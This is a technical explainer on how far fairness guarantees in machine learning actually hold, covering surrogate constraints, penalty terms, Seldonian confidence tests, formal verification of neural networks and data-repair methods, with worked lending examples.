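The guarantee does not cover a single model because only the mixture has to meet the constraint. Suppose a mixture chooses between two models with equal probability, and one favours group 1 by 0.10 while the other favours group 2 by 0.10. The gaps cancel out in the mixture, but each model still has a gap of 0.10. A finer grid may not help if no single model has a smaller gap.

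The rule for selecting a model may not enforce a limit on the fairness violation. Fairlearn tries ten values of the fairness penalty by default and picks the model with the lowest weighted sum of error and violation. With the default equal weights, a model with an error of 0.20 and a violation of 0.10 beats one with an error of 0.29 and a violation of 0.02, even if a lender wanted a violation of at most 0.05.

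In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results closely matched those of the mixture. They ruled out grid search for four groups because the grid would have three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

### Why the gap can be twice the bound

A bound of 0.05 allows two groups' approval rates to differ by up to 0.10, because the constraint compares each group with the overall rate, and one group can be 0.05 above it while another is 0.05 below. In an example from Fairlearn, ten people are split into two equal groups with approval rates of 60% and 20%. The overall rate is 40%, so each group is 0.2 from it, but the gap between the groups is 0.4.

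With two groups, the gap equals the smaller group's distance from the overall rate divided by the larger group's share of the population. The gap is twice that distance when the groups are equal in size, and 1.5 times that distance for the lender, whose group 1 has two-thirds of the applicants. With more groups, the gap can be twice the largest distance of any group from the overall rate, whatever the group sizes, so a user who needs a gap of at most α should set the bound on that distance to α/2.

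Ratio constraints have the same problem. Fairlearn can require every group's approval rate to be between r and 1/r times the overall rate, so two groups can have an impact ratio as low as r². Setting r to 0.8 allows an impact ratio of 0.64, and meeting the four-fifths rule on the training data requires an r of about 0.894.

Celis and colleagues constrain the ratio between groups directly. This constraint is generally non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Their meta-algorithm, in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), therefore uses a subroutine that solves an easier problem, in which each group has a fixed lower and upper limit. For example, if every group's approval rate is between 40% and 50%, the impact ratio is at least 0.8. Limits of 48% and 60% would also work, so the algorithm has to find the limits that give the lowest error.

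### Surrogate constraints

The game requires many rounds of training. Zafar and colleagues, and later Donini and colleagues, proposed training a model under a single, simpler constraint. The model gives each person a score, which can be negative, and accepts everyone with a score above zero. An acceptance rate is hard to optimise because a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Both methods therefore use the score in place of the yes-or-no decision, so the constraint only requires the groups to have similar mean scores. For equal opportunity, the constraint compares the mean scores of people whose true label is 1.

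Equal means don't imply equal acceptance rates, as six people are enough to show:

| | Scores | Mean score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Group B | −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The surrogate constraint holds exactly, but the demographic parity gap is 1/3. The gap can be much larger. If nine people in group A score 1 and the tenth scores −9, and group B has the same scores with the signs reversed, both groups' mean scores are still zero, but the acceptance rates are 90% and 10%.

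The surrogate also doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Adding 1.5 to all six scores leaves the difference in means at zero, but the model now accepts two-thirds of group A and everyone in group B. Adding 3 instead makes it accept everyone, so the gap in acceptance rates disappears. The surrogate can therefore be zero whether the model favours A, favours B or treats them equally.

*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint, and its derivation shows the weakness. If all scores are between −M and M, the acceptance gap is at most 1 + d/M, where d is the largest difference in means that the constraint allows. Because d is never negative, this bound is always at least 1, and an acceptance gap can never exceed 1, so the bound rules out no model. In practice, users tune d.

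Zafar and colleagues later used a surrogate that replaces positive scores with zero. It follows the true gap more closely but makes the problem harder to optimise. The six people's scores also satisfy this constraint, since their mean becomes −2/3 in both groups.

### How surrogates fail on real data

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) tested the linear surrogate on real data with the allowed difference in means set to zero. The table shows averages over ten runs, with and without Zafar and colleagues' constraint. The protected attribute is sex or gender in all three datasets.

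| Data and model | Difference in mean scores, without | Difference in mean scores, with | Parity gap, without | Parity gap, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Adult, linear | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CelebA photos, linear | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

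The constraint almost eliminated the difference in means every time, but it substantially reduced the parity gap only in the linear models for the Dutch and Adult data. The reduction on Adult means little, because the model's 24% error rate was the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

Flexible models do worse because they can equalise the mean scores by giving a few people extreme scores, like the −9 above, without changing many decisions. Lohaus and colleagues found that changing the fairness setting had no effect on the gap for complex models. It had an effect again when they used stronger regularisation, which keeps the model simple.

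The surrogate methods also became fairer when Lohaus and colleagues chose the other settings for fairness as well as accuracy. They were then as fair as the best alternatives on most datasets, though they still failed with the linear model on CelebA. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the constraint and how much from the search over settings.

### Bounding the surrogate's error

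Donini and colleagues proved that the true sample gap is at most the surrogate gap plus a correction. The correction depends on how far each group's scores are, on average, from +1 for people the model accepts and −1 for people it rejects. In the example with six people, the correction is 1/3, which is the entire gap. Training doesn't control the correction, and the developer can calculate it only once the model is trained. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the developer can then calculate the gap directly.

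*Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) instead uses two convex constraints, one limiting the gap in each direction. It also proves how to set the two limits so that the true sample gap stays within a chosen tolerance. But the constraints are very loose. For the six people, the hinge-function version gives an upper estimate of 1.67 for a true gap of 0.33. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model satisfied both constraints for any tolerance up to 1.13. Since the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, the theorem gave no useful guarantee on that dataset.

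Lohaus and colleagues propose a method, SearchFair, that uses a surrogate for the fairness gap only to generate candidate models. It adds λ times the surrogate to the training objective, and varying λ takes the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between must give a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair finds that value by binary search. The surrogate can be a crude approximation as long as it moves the true gap from one side of zero to the other.

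On CelebA with a linear model, SearchFair reduced the gap to 0.02, while the error rose from 16% to 19%. Cotter and colleagues' method for non-convex constraints did about as well overall. SearchFair's proof requires the population gap, but in practice SearchFair uses the sample gap. The guarantee is exact for a known distribution, like that of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, but has no finite-sample bound. It does not cover accuracy either, and on Adult SearchFair produced a model that predicted a low income for almost everybody.

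A closer approximation can also make a model's fairness less stable. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) develops a tighter convex relaxation and reports a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than with the surrogates of Zafar and colleagues, which produced models that gave everyone nearly the same score. But constraining the sample gap tended to produce models with many scores close to zero, the decision threshold. Slight changes in the data then move people across the threshold, so a model that looks fair in training may not be fair on new records. The cruder surrogates discourage scores near zero because they depend on each score's distance from it.

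### Penalty terms

If training penalises disparity with a fixed weight λ, nothing raises λ when the disparity remains too high. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) analyses an idealised institution that knows each group's score distribution. As λ grows from zero to infinity, the institution's best policy moves from maximising profit to satisfying the fairness constraint exactly.

In principle, λ could bound the gap on the training data. A model that refuses everybody has no gap, so a model that minimises error + λ × gap has a gap of at most the refuse-everybody error divided by λ. For Adult, where that error is about 25%, λ = 5 would limit the sample gap to 0.05. But this argument requires the exact minimum, which training code usually can't find because the objective has jumps. If the penalty uses a surrogate, the same argument bounds only the surrogate, and the example of the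 six people shows that this guarantees little about the gap itself. In practice, developers try several values of λ and keep the one with the best results.

The fairness gap that remains after training can depend heavily on the choice of penalty. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. With 2,500 training records, three penalties aimed at demographic parity between men and women left gaps of 0.026, 0.098 and 0.136 on test data. These figures come from particular settings and don't rank the penalties in general, but they show that knowing only that a model was trained with a demographic parity penalty gives little indication of the remaining gap. The same is true of adversarial training, where the penalty depends on how well a second model can guess the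 protected attribute.

### Fairness overfitting

A flexible model can meet a constraint on its training data by memorising individual records. In the lender's table, approving four more of group 2's good borrowers would close the equal opportunity gap, but memorising those four would not narrow the gap among future applicants.

SearchFair may have had this problem on small datasets. Its flexible version, trained on 1,500 records on crime in US communities, left an equal opportunity gap of 0.30 on test data, although the method aims for a gap of zero on the training data. Lohaus and colleagues also suspect slight overfitting on German Credit, where SearchFair was no fairer than an unconstrained model.

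Laakom and colleagues measured fairness overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. On COMPAS, they found it in ordinary training and with the three penalties, especially when there were few records. Some penalties reduced it slightly, but others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

Part of this difference is measurement noise. Laakom and colleagues define the gap on new data as the average absolute gap in fresh samples of the same size. Even a fair model that accepts half of each group has an average absolute gap of about 0.056 in samples with 100 people per group. If training pushes the gap in the training sample to zero, this model appears to overfit by 0.056 although its true gap is zero.

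In its simplest form, their bound for demographic parity is

overfitting ≤ √( (n/2) · (1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2))² · I )

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, which the full theorem averages over random samples. I is the mutual information between the model and the training records, without their labels. It measures how much the finished model reveals about the particular records it was trained on, and it is zero for a model chosen without looking at them.

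For the lender's groups of 200 and 100, the bound is 0.18√I. For groups of 290 and 10, it is 1.06√I, which guarantees nothing once I reaches 1. The bound for equalized odds depends on the smallest combination of label and group, here the 40 good borrowers in group 2, so it is 0.58√I.

This bound takes into account what the training algorithm does, whereas the ε in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues has to cover the worst model available. But it limits only the average over many training samples and gives no failure probability for the one sample a lender has. It applies to any prediction between 0 and 1, so if the model outputs probabilities, the bound concerns the difference in mean probabilities, not in approval rates.

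The mutual information of a neural network's weights is often too large or too difficult to estimate, so Laakom and colleagues derive tighter bounds. They take pairs of records, choose one of each pair at random for training, and estimate how much the fairness measurements reveal about the choice. These bounds followed the measured overfitting well on COMPAS and Adult. But each point in their plots required 1,050 training runs, and the method needs twice as many records as it trains on. A lender with that much spare data could more easily use it to test the finished model.

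The theory suggests that balanced groups should reduce overfitting, so Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. These are the test gaps on COMPAS between men and women:

| Penalty | 250 records | 250 records, balanced | 2,500 records | 2,500 records, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
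| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing the batches reduced the gap every time, by about 90% in two cases. Laakom and colleagues present this as support for their theorems, but n₁ and n₂ count the people in the whole training set, and balancing the batches doesn't change them. Without balancing, HSIC's gap also hardly fell with ten times as much data, whereas a gap caused by overfitting should have shrunk. More likely, balanced batches give the penalty a better estimate of the disparity, so it already works better on the training data.

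## Testing or verifying a finished model

Training a model with a surrogate or a penalty usually gives no useful bound on its disparity among future applicants, but a lender can still get one by testing the finished model on records it didn't use for training. This bound holds however the lender trained the model, even if training didn't find the best solution, because the proof concerns only the test.

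### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built such a test into the learning algorithm itself. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of disparity, a tolerance α and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

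1. It splits the data into a training part and a test part.
2. It uses the training part to produce one candidate model.
3. It uses the test part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's disparity, which is a number that falls below the true disparity with probability at most δ.
4. It releases the candidate if the bound is no higher than α. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

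Because the candidate doesn't depend on the test records, a candidate that exceeds the tolerance passes with probability at most δ. The user can choose almost any measure of disparity that the algorithm can estimate from data. The developers' website, UMass' *AI Safety*, gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the difference between men's and women's false negative rates.

One version, for linear regression, uses only 20% of the data for training and the other 80% for the test. Training selects the most accurate model that is predicted to pass, with a wider margin than the test requires. If the model passes, the lender can't retrain it on all the data and keep the guarantee, which covers only the model that was tested.

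The algorithm may return "No Solution Found" because the test sample is too small or because the user asked for limits that no useful model can meet together, so this result doesn't show that the candidate is unfair. In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020), a classifier of face photos failed a similar test at a tolerance of 0.05 because there were too few test records, even though its measured demographic parity gap was only 0.007. If the algorithm returns no model, the lender can keep its existing way of making decisions, if it has one.

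An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore adds a second goal, consistency. If a nontrivial fair model exists, the probability that the algorithm returns a fair one should approach 1 as the training data grow.

The failure probability is calculated over every run of the algorithm, including those that return no model, so it isn't the chance that a released model is unfair. Suppose the lender's training method always produces models with a gap of 0.12. At a tolerance of 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the test rejects at least 95% of them, but any model it releases is unfair. A pass is therefore more reassuring when the training method usually produces fair models.

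The same test works for a model bought from a vendor, but it can only accept or reject that model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a way to make an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its outputs. Its guarantee limits the expected risk. A Seldonian bound is more conservative, but it protects better against a bad outcome on an unlucky sample.

### Experiments on student grades

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. They first predicted grade point averages on a four-point scale from nine entrance exam scores, and measured disparity as the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of 0.27 or 0.28. With a tolerance of 0.05, three versions of the Seldonian approach left differences of 0.01 to 0.03,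 but their prediction errors were slightly larger. Each run left out a single student, so all the runs used almost the same data. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on these data, but it doesn't measure how often the method would fail on a fresh sample.

A second experiment is better evidence about the failure probability. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. For each of several training set sizes, they drew 250 training sets and measured the disparity on other students, using five fairness measures that included demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The Seldonian classifiers exceeded the tolerance in fewer than 5% of trials for every measure and training set size.

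Agarwal et al.'s method and Zafar et al.'s surrogate constraint often exceeded the tolerance when the training sets were small, even for the measures they were designed for. Some other comparisons are less informative. In the equal opportunity comparison, for example, Thomas et al. ran Agarwal et al.'s method with a constraint on equalized odds instead.

The tolerances were also fairly loose, at 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.35 for equalized odds. In some settings, the Seldonian classifiers had low accuracy or often returned no model, although both problems shrank with more data.

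### Computing the bound

Suppose the lender tests a model on 2,000 new applicants from each group, and the model accepts 42% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The measured demographic parity gap is 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured rate can be from the true one. For n independent applicants, the distance is at most

√( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ′, whatever the true rate.

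For an overall δ of 0.05, the lender can allow a failure probability of 0.025 for each group. The formula gives √(ln(80)/4,000), or about 0.033. In the worst case, group 1's true rate is 0.453 and group 2's is 0.367, so the gap is at most about 0.086. The model passes at a tolerance of 0.10 and fails at 0.05. With the same acceptance rates, passing at 0.05 would require about 9,700 people per group.

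This calculation allows for the largest possible error in both groups at once, in opposite directions, which is very unlikely. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the rates gives a smaller margin. A t-test gives a smaller one still, because it estimates from the sample how much the difference varies:

| Method | Margin | Upper bound on the gap | Tolerance 0.10 | Tolerance 0.05 |
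|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each group separately | 0.066 | 0.086 | Pass | Fail |
| Hoeffding, on the difference | 0.043 | 0.063 | Pass | Fail |
| t-test | 0.0305 | 0.0505 | Pass | Fail |

The t-test result is so close to 0.05 that whether the model passes depends on how δ is allocated. The bounds in the table use the same approach as Thomas and colleagues, which splits δ between the two directions in which the gap could exceed the tolerance. This is stricter than necessary for a tolerance fixed in advance, because the true gap can be too large in only one direction. With the full 5% for each direction, the t-test bound would be 0.046 and the model would pass.

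But the t-test is approximate. It treats the measured difference as normally distributed, which is nearly true for 2,000 people per group and rates around 40%, but can be badly wrong for small groups or rare approvals. Suppose a model approves nobody in group 1 and 5% of group 2, and the lender tests it on 40 people from each group. There is a 13% chance that the sample contains no approvals. The measured gap and its estimated variation are then both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero even though the true gap is 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the model would pass about 13% of the time, while the guarantee allows at most 5%.

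Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". They accept the weaker guarantee because the exact one can require too much data. On simulated job applicants, with a tolerance of 0.1, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a model in more than half of runs. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its models exceeded the tolerance in fewer than 5% of runs. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a t-test in its experiments with FRG, a method for transforming data.

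For equal opportunity, the calculation is the same, but n is the number of people in each group who would repay. The lender needs true labels for its test records, and it usually lacks these labels for applicants it refused.

### Retrying until a model passes

If a model fails, the lender may be tempted to train another and test it on the same 4,000 people. Suppose it tries N models that all slightly exceed the tolerance, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be

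1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

The formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives 92% for 50 models. The real chance may be lower because tests on the same people aren't independent, but 5% is no longer a valid limit. The problem is worse if the lender adjusts the model after each test to reduce the measured gap, because the test records then effectively become training data.

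Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, show how to test many candidates on one dataset. The candidates might be 50 settings of group 2's threshold for the same trained model. For each one, the lender computes a p-value, which limits how likely such a favourable result would be if the candidate exceeded the tolerance. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the p-value that follows from Hoeffding's inequality for an average loss. For a gap between two groups of n people each, the same inequality gives

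p = exp( −n(α − measured gap)² )

when the measured gap is below α. The lender's model has a p-value of about 0.000003 at a tolerance of 0.10 and 0.17 at a tolerance of 0.05.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, accepts only candidates with a p-value of at most δ/N. With 50 candidates the limit is 0.001, and the lender's model still passes at a tolerance of 0.10. It would pass even with 18,000 candidates. With the cruder calculation, which uses separate bounds for each group, the model fails at 50 candidates because its upper bound rises from 0.086 to 0.111.

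With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes the corrected test is within the tolerance, so the lender can pick the most accurate of these, even if it measures accuracy on the same test records. FaiREE's final theorem divides δ by the number of candidates for the same reason.

The lender does not need to divide δ if it can put the candidates in a sensible order before seeing the test data. For example, it might expect models trained with a larger fairness penalty to have smaller gaps. It would then test the model with the largest penalty first, continue with smaller penalties, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ because an unfair model can pass only if the first unfair model in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. This procedure is called fixed sequence testing. Its disadvantage is that a poor order can end the search before it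 reaches any good candidates.

Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate their method on image and medical data, not on fairness, but their theorem applies to any measure with a valid p-value. They also assume that the test records are independent draws from one population. If no candidate passes, the method returns none.

A lender that didn't list its candidate models in advance can still use δ/N for each test if it sets a maximum of N attempts, learns only whether each model passed, and stops at the first pass. Until a model passes, the lender learns only that every earlier model failed, so the test data can't influence which model it tries next. This argument fails if the lender sees the measured gaps.

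### What a solver proves about a neural network

Formal verification treats the finished network as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about every input in a given region. It doesn't need a sample of applicants, so the result has no failure probability.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks whether changing only a protected attribute can ever change a network's decision. It gives two copies of the network and the range of each input, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for two people who are identical except for the protected attribute but receive different decisions. If it finds such a pair, the network is unfair. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair for all inputs within those ranges. If it runs out of time, the result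 is unknown.

A search can miss pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but get different predictions, so finding none doesn't by itself prove that none exist. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that explores a network's possible computations one path at a time. Its "no witness" result proves that no such pair exists only if the tool has explored every path and represented the network exactly.

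The search is difficult because each hidden neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on. With n neurons the solver may have to consider 2ⁿ cases, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Fairify reduces the work by dividing the input region into smaller parts and removing neurons that it can prove are inactive there. If this isn't enough, it can also remove neurons that were almost always inactive in simulations. The proof then covers the reduced network, so the developer has to use that network instead of the original.

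Even so, *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that none of the 25 networks in Biswas and Rajan's evaluation was proved fair. Nineteen were proved unfair and six remained undecided. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) found that Fairify could certify only networks with up to 100 neurons, far fewer than in networks that process images or text.

### Faster proofs with intervals

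FairQuant, the method of Kim and colleagues, is faster because it calculates a range of possible values for each neuron instead of examining every case. These ranges always include the true values but can be too wide. A small network, adapted from an example by Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

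h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

The network approves an applicant if 2 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ is at least zero. Each hidden neuron can reach 14, so the simplest interval calculation gives a lowest score of −0.8 and can't rule out a refusal. But h₁ reaches 14 only when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, and h₂ is then 2. The true lowest score is 0.4, so the network approves everyone.

FairQuant tracks the ranges more carefully than this. If its result for a region is inconclusive, it splits the region and analyzes each part, because smaller regions usually give tighter ranges. In Kim and colleagues' example, a network makes hiring decisions from sex, five possible interview scores and six possible levels of experience, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. FairQuant's result for all 30 pairs together is inconclusive, but after splitting them it certifies the 12 pairs with a score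 of 4 or 5, and then the six with a score of 3. This proves that the network treats at least 60% of the pairs equally.

On networks trained on four common fairness datasets, FairQuant often finished in seconds, whereas Fairify often timed out after 30 minutes. But the percentage FairQuant gives is a share of possible inputs, not of people. A network that is fair for 80% of the input region could still be unfair to most real applicants if they are concentrated in the other 20%. Many of the inputs FairQuant certifies may also describe people who don't exist.

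### Group gaps depend on a population model

A solver can determine which inputs a network accepts, but the demographic parity gap also depends on how common those inputs are in each group. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore combine the network with a probability distribution of inputs for each group. They calculate the exact input regions that the network accepts, then add up the probability that each group's distribution assigns to those regions.

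The result is only as accurate as the supplied distributions. Suppose a network accepts everyone who earns more than $30,000, and the distributions put 60% of group 1 and 55% of group 2 above that income. The calculated gap is 0.05. If the true figure for group 2 is 45%, the real gap is 0.15, even though the solver's calculation was correct. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimate the distributions from data, which reintroduces sampling error that the proof doesn't account for.

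They also offer a measure that doesn't require an input distribution, the volume of the input region where the two groups receive different decisions. In 11 of 16 trials, the model with the smallest volume also had the smallest probability-weighted difference. Volume is therefore a useful guide for comparing models, but it can't bound the share of people affected.

Their calculation becomes infeasible with relatively few inputs. It divides the input region into a grid, and 11 continuous inputs with 10 intervals each give 10¹¹ cells. 11 categorical inputs with 10 options each give just as many combinations. The grid also makes the probabilities approximate, so the final figure isn't a strict bound unless the user adds an allowance for that error.

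### Individual fairness and the choice of similarity

Fairify and FairQuant certify individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. In the simplest version, two people are similar if they differ only in a protected attribute. Any model that doesn't use the protected attribute meets this requirement, so no solver is needed to prove it. The lender's original model uses only income, debts and payment history, so it is individually fair in this sense for every possible applicant, even though its demographic parity gap is 0.17. Other inputs, such as a zip code, can reveal the protected attribute, as Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues point out.

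Reducing a group gap can also violate individual fairness. Thresholds of 0.50 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 2 close the lender's equal opportunity gap, but an applicant with a score of 0.46 then gets a loan only if they are in group 2.

Biswas and Rajan also define a stricter version, ε-fairness, which requires the same decision even for people who also differ slightly in other attributes, for example by five years of age. If this must hold over the whole input region, a woman of 30 must receive the same decision as an otherwise identical man of 35, who must receive the same decision as a woman of 40, and so on. The decision therefore can't depend on age at all. If every other attribute is numerical and has a similar allowance, only a model that makes the same decision for everybody can pass.

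Ma and colleagues avoid this by requiring equal treatment only around a list of chosen inputs. To repair a network, their method, ProF, first retrains the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values. A solver then finds a change to the final layer that provably gives the same decision throughout the neighbourhood of each listed input. For other inputs, the improvement is measured but not proved. On average, individual fairness improved by 96% on the full datasets and by 93% across the input region, compared with 71% and 73% for the best existing method.

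Zhang and Sun instead aim to guarantee individual fairness over the whole input region during training. They start with a network that is easy to prove fair, such as one that gives everyone nearly the same score, and update it in ways that keep it easy to prove fair. This avoids verifying an accurate network afterwards, which is much harder. But they too use the simple definition, which compares individuals who differ only in the protected attribute, so their guarantee doesn't rule out a large gap between groups.

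Another option is to let scores differ in proportion to how different two people are. This avoids the chain from one age to the next, but someone still has to decide how to measure the difference. A two-year career break might count as a minor difference between two applicants or a major one. Repayment data can show whether career breaks predict defaults, but not whether it is fair to treat people differently because of them. A certificate for one measure of difference may not hold for another.

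### Counterfactual fairness and causal diagrams

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different. Kim and colleagues describe changing only the protected attribute as a simple form of this idea. But if a woman had been a man, her income or work history might also have been different, so a test of counterfactual fairness has to change those inputs too.

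Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables affect which others, and equations that give the size of each effect. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $30,000 and refuses a woman who earns $28,000. In its data, women earn $3,000 less than men on average. If the gap exists because employers underpay women, the diagram needs an arrow from sex to income. As a man, she might have earned $31,000 and received the loan, so the decision is counterfactually unfair.

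The same difference could arise because the lender's advertising reaches women mainly in low-wage towns and men mainly in high-wage ones. Sex then has no effect on income in the diagram. She would still have earned $28,000 as a man, so the decision is counterfactually fair. Both explanations can fit the lender's records equally well.

The lender can rule out some diagrams. Income can't affect a person's sex at birth, for example, and records from each town would help to test the advertising explanation. But data can't settle every case, because nobody observes the same person both as a woman and as a man. Suppose half the women and half the men earn $20,000 and the rest earn $40,000. If sex has no effect on anyone's income, the lender's $30,000 threshold is counterfactually fair to everybody. But the data would look identical if each person would have earned the other amount as the other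 sex, and then the threshold would be counterfactually fair to nobody.

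## Changing the data or its representation

A lender can test its own model, but an organisation that only supplies data, such as a credit bureau, may never see the models its customers build. For most pre-processing methods, the proofs cover only the changed data, not the models trained on it. A few methods have a proved bound on the demographic parity gap of every model trained on the changed data.

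### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing, which gives each training record a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

weight = (share of records in the group × share of records with the label) / (share of records with both)

The product in the numerator is the share of records that would have both that group and that label if the two were unrelated. In the lender's table, a third of the applicants are in group 2 and 53.3% of all applicants would repay, so if group and repayment were unrelated, 17.8% of the records would be group 2 applicants who would repay. The actual share is only 13.3%, or 40 records, so each of these records gets a weight of 1.33.

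| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 120 | 0.89 | 106.7 |
| Group 1, would default | 80 | 1.17 | 93.3 |
| Group 2, would repay | 40 | 1.33 | 53.3 |
| Group 2, would default | 60 | 0.78 | 46.7 |

In the weighted data, 53.3% of each group would repay, compared with 60% and 40% before. Group and label are now exactly independent, and the same arithmetic gives this result for any dataset that contains all four combinations of group and label.

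This doesn't constrain the model's decisions, because the model predicts from income, debts and payment history. If these inputs predicted repayment perfectly, a model that classified every record correctly would have no errors to weight, so it would be the best model with or without the weights. It would approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, a gap of 0.20. When the inputs are less informative, the weights change decisions, because wrongly refusing a good borrower from group 2 now counts as 1.33 errors and wrongly approving a defaulter from that group counts as only 0.78. How much the gap narrows depends on the data and the training algorithm.

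Agarwal and colleagues' method also weights the records, but it adjusts the weights after each round of training, whereas reweighing sets them once, with no check on the model.

Kamiran and Calders write only that a classifier's predictions are "likely" to be fairer after such a change to the data. Holistic AI, a company with its own fairness toolkit, is less careful and writes that training on the weighted data "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". The developers of another toolkit, AIF360, describe the aim as "to ensure fairness before classification". This is accurate but easy to misread, because "before" limits the claim to the data and leaves out the classifier's predictions.

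In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, the remaining gap depended on the type of model. One of their other methods, preferential sampling, duplicates or deletes records near the decision boundary until the labels balance. On the Adult data, it reduced the gap of a nearest-neighbour classifier on new records from 0.179 to 0.001. A decision tree still had a gap of 0.033, down from 0.165, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but offered a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Deleting the protected attribute, sex, barely changed the decision tree's gap on Adult, which was 0.165 with it and 0.167 without it.

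### Repairing the inputs

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) presents the disparate impact remover, which changes the inputs but not the labels. It finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of these values, which is their midpoint when there are two groups.

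In Feldman and colleagues' invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get a repaired score of 625. After the repair, each group's scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

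Feldman and colleagues prove that full repair gives an attribute the same distribution in every group and keeps the order of people within each group. Any model that uses only this attribute must then approve the same share of each group. This guarantee is much stronger than the one for reweighing because it constrains the model's decisions. It is exact only for the data used to compute the ranks, so approval rates for future applicants may still differ slightly between groups.

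The theorem covers only one attribute. If there are several, the method repairs each separately, and the combination of repaired attributes can still reveal the group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debts. In group 1 the people with high incomes are the ones with high debts, while in group 2 they are the ones with low debts. The repair changes nothing, because each attribute already has the same distribution in both groups. A model that approves applicants whose income and debts are both high or both low therefore still approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

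Feldman and colleagues also offer partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way and so preserves more information. They do not prove that this limits disparity. For one version, they only conjecture that more repair means more fairness. A bound is difficult for the other version, which moves each value a fixed fraction of the distance. For example, if everyone in group 1 earns $50,000 and everyone in group 2 earns $30,000, a 90% repair gives $41,000 and $39,000, and a cut-off of $40,000 still separates the groups completely.

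The method also requires knowing each new applicant's group. In the test-score example, a cut-off of 625 on the repaired scores is the same as a cut-off of 750 for women and 500 for men, so the repair raises the same legal problem as using different thresholds.

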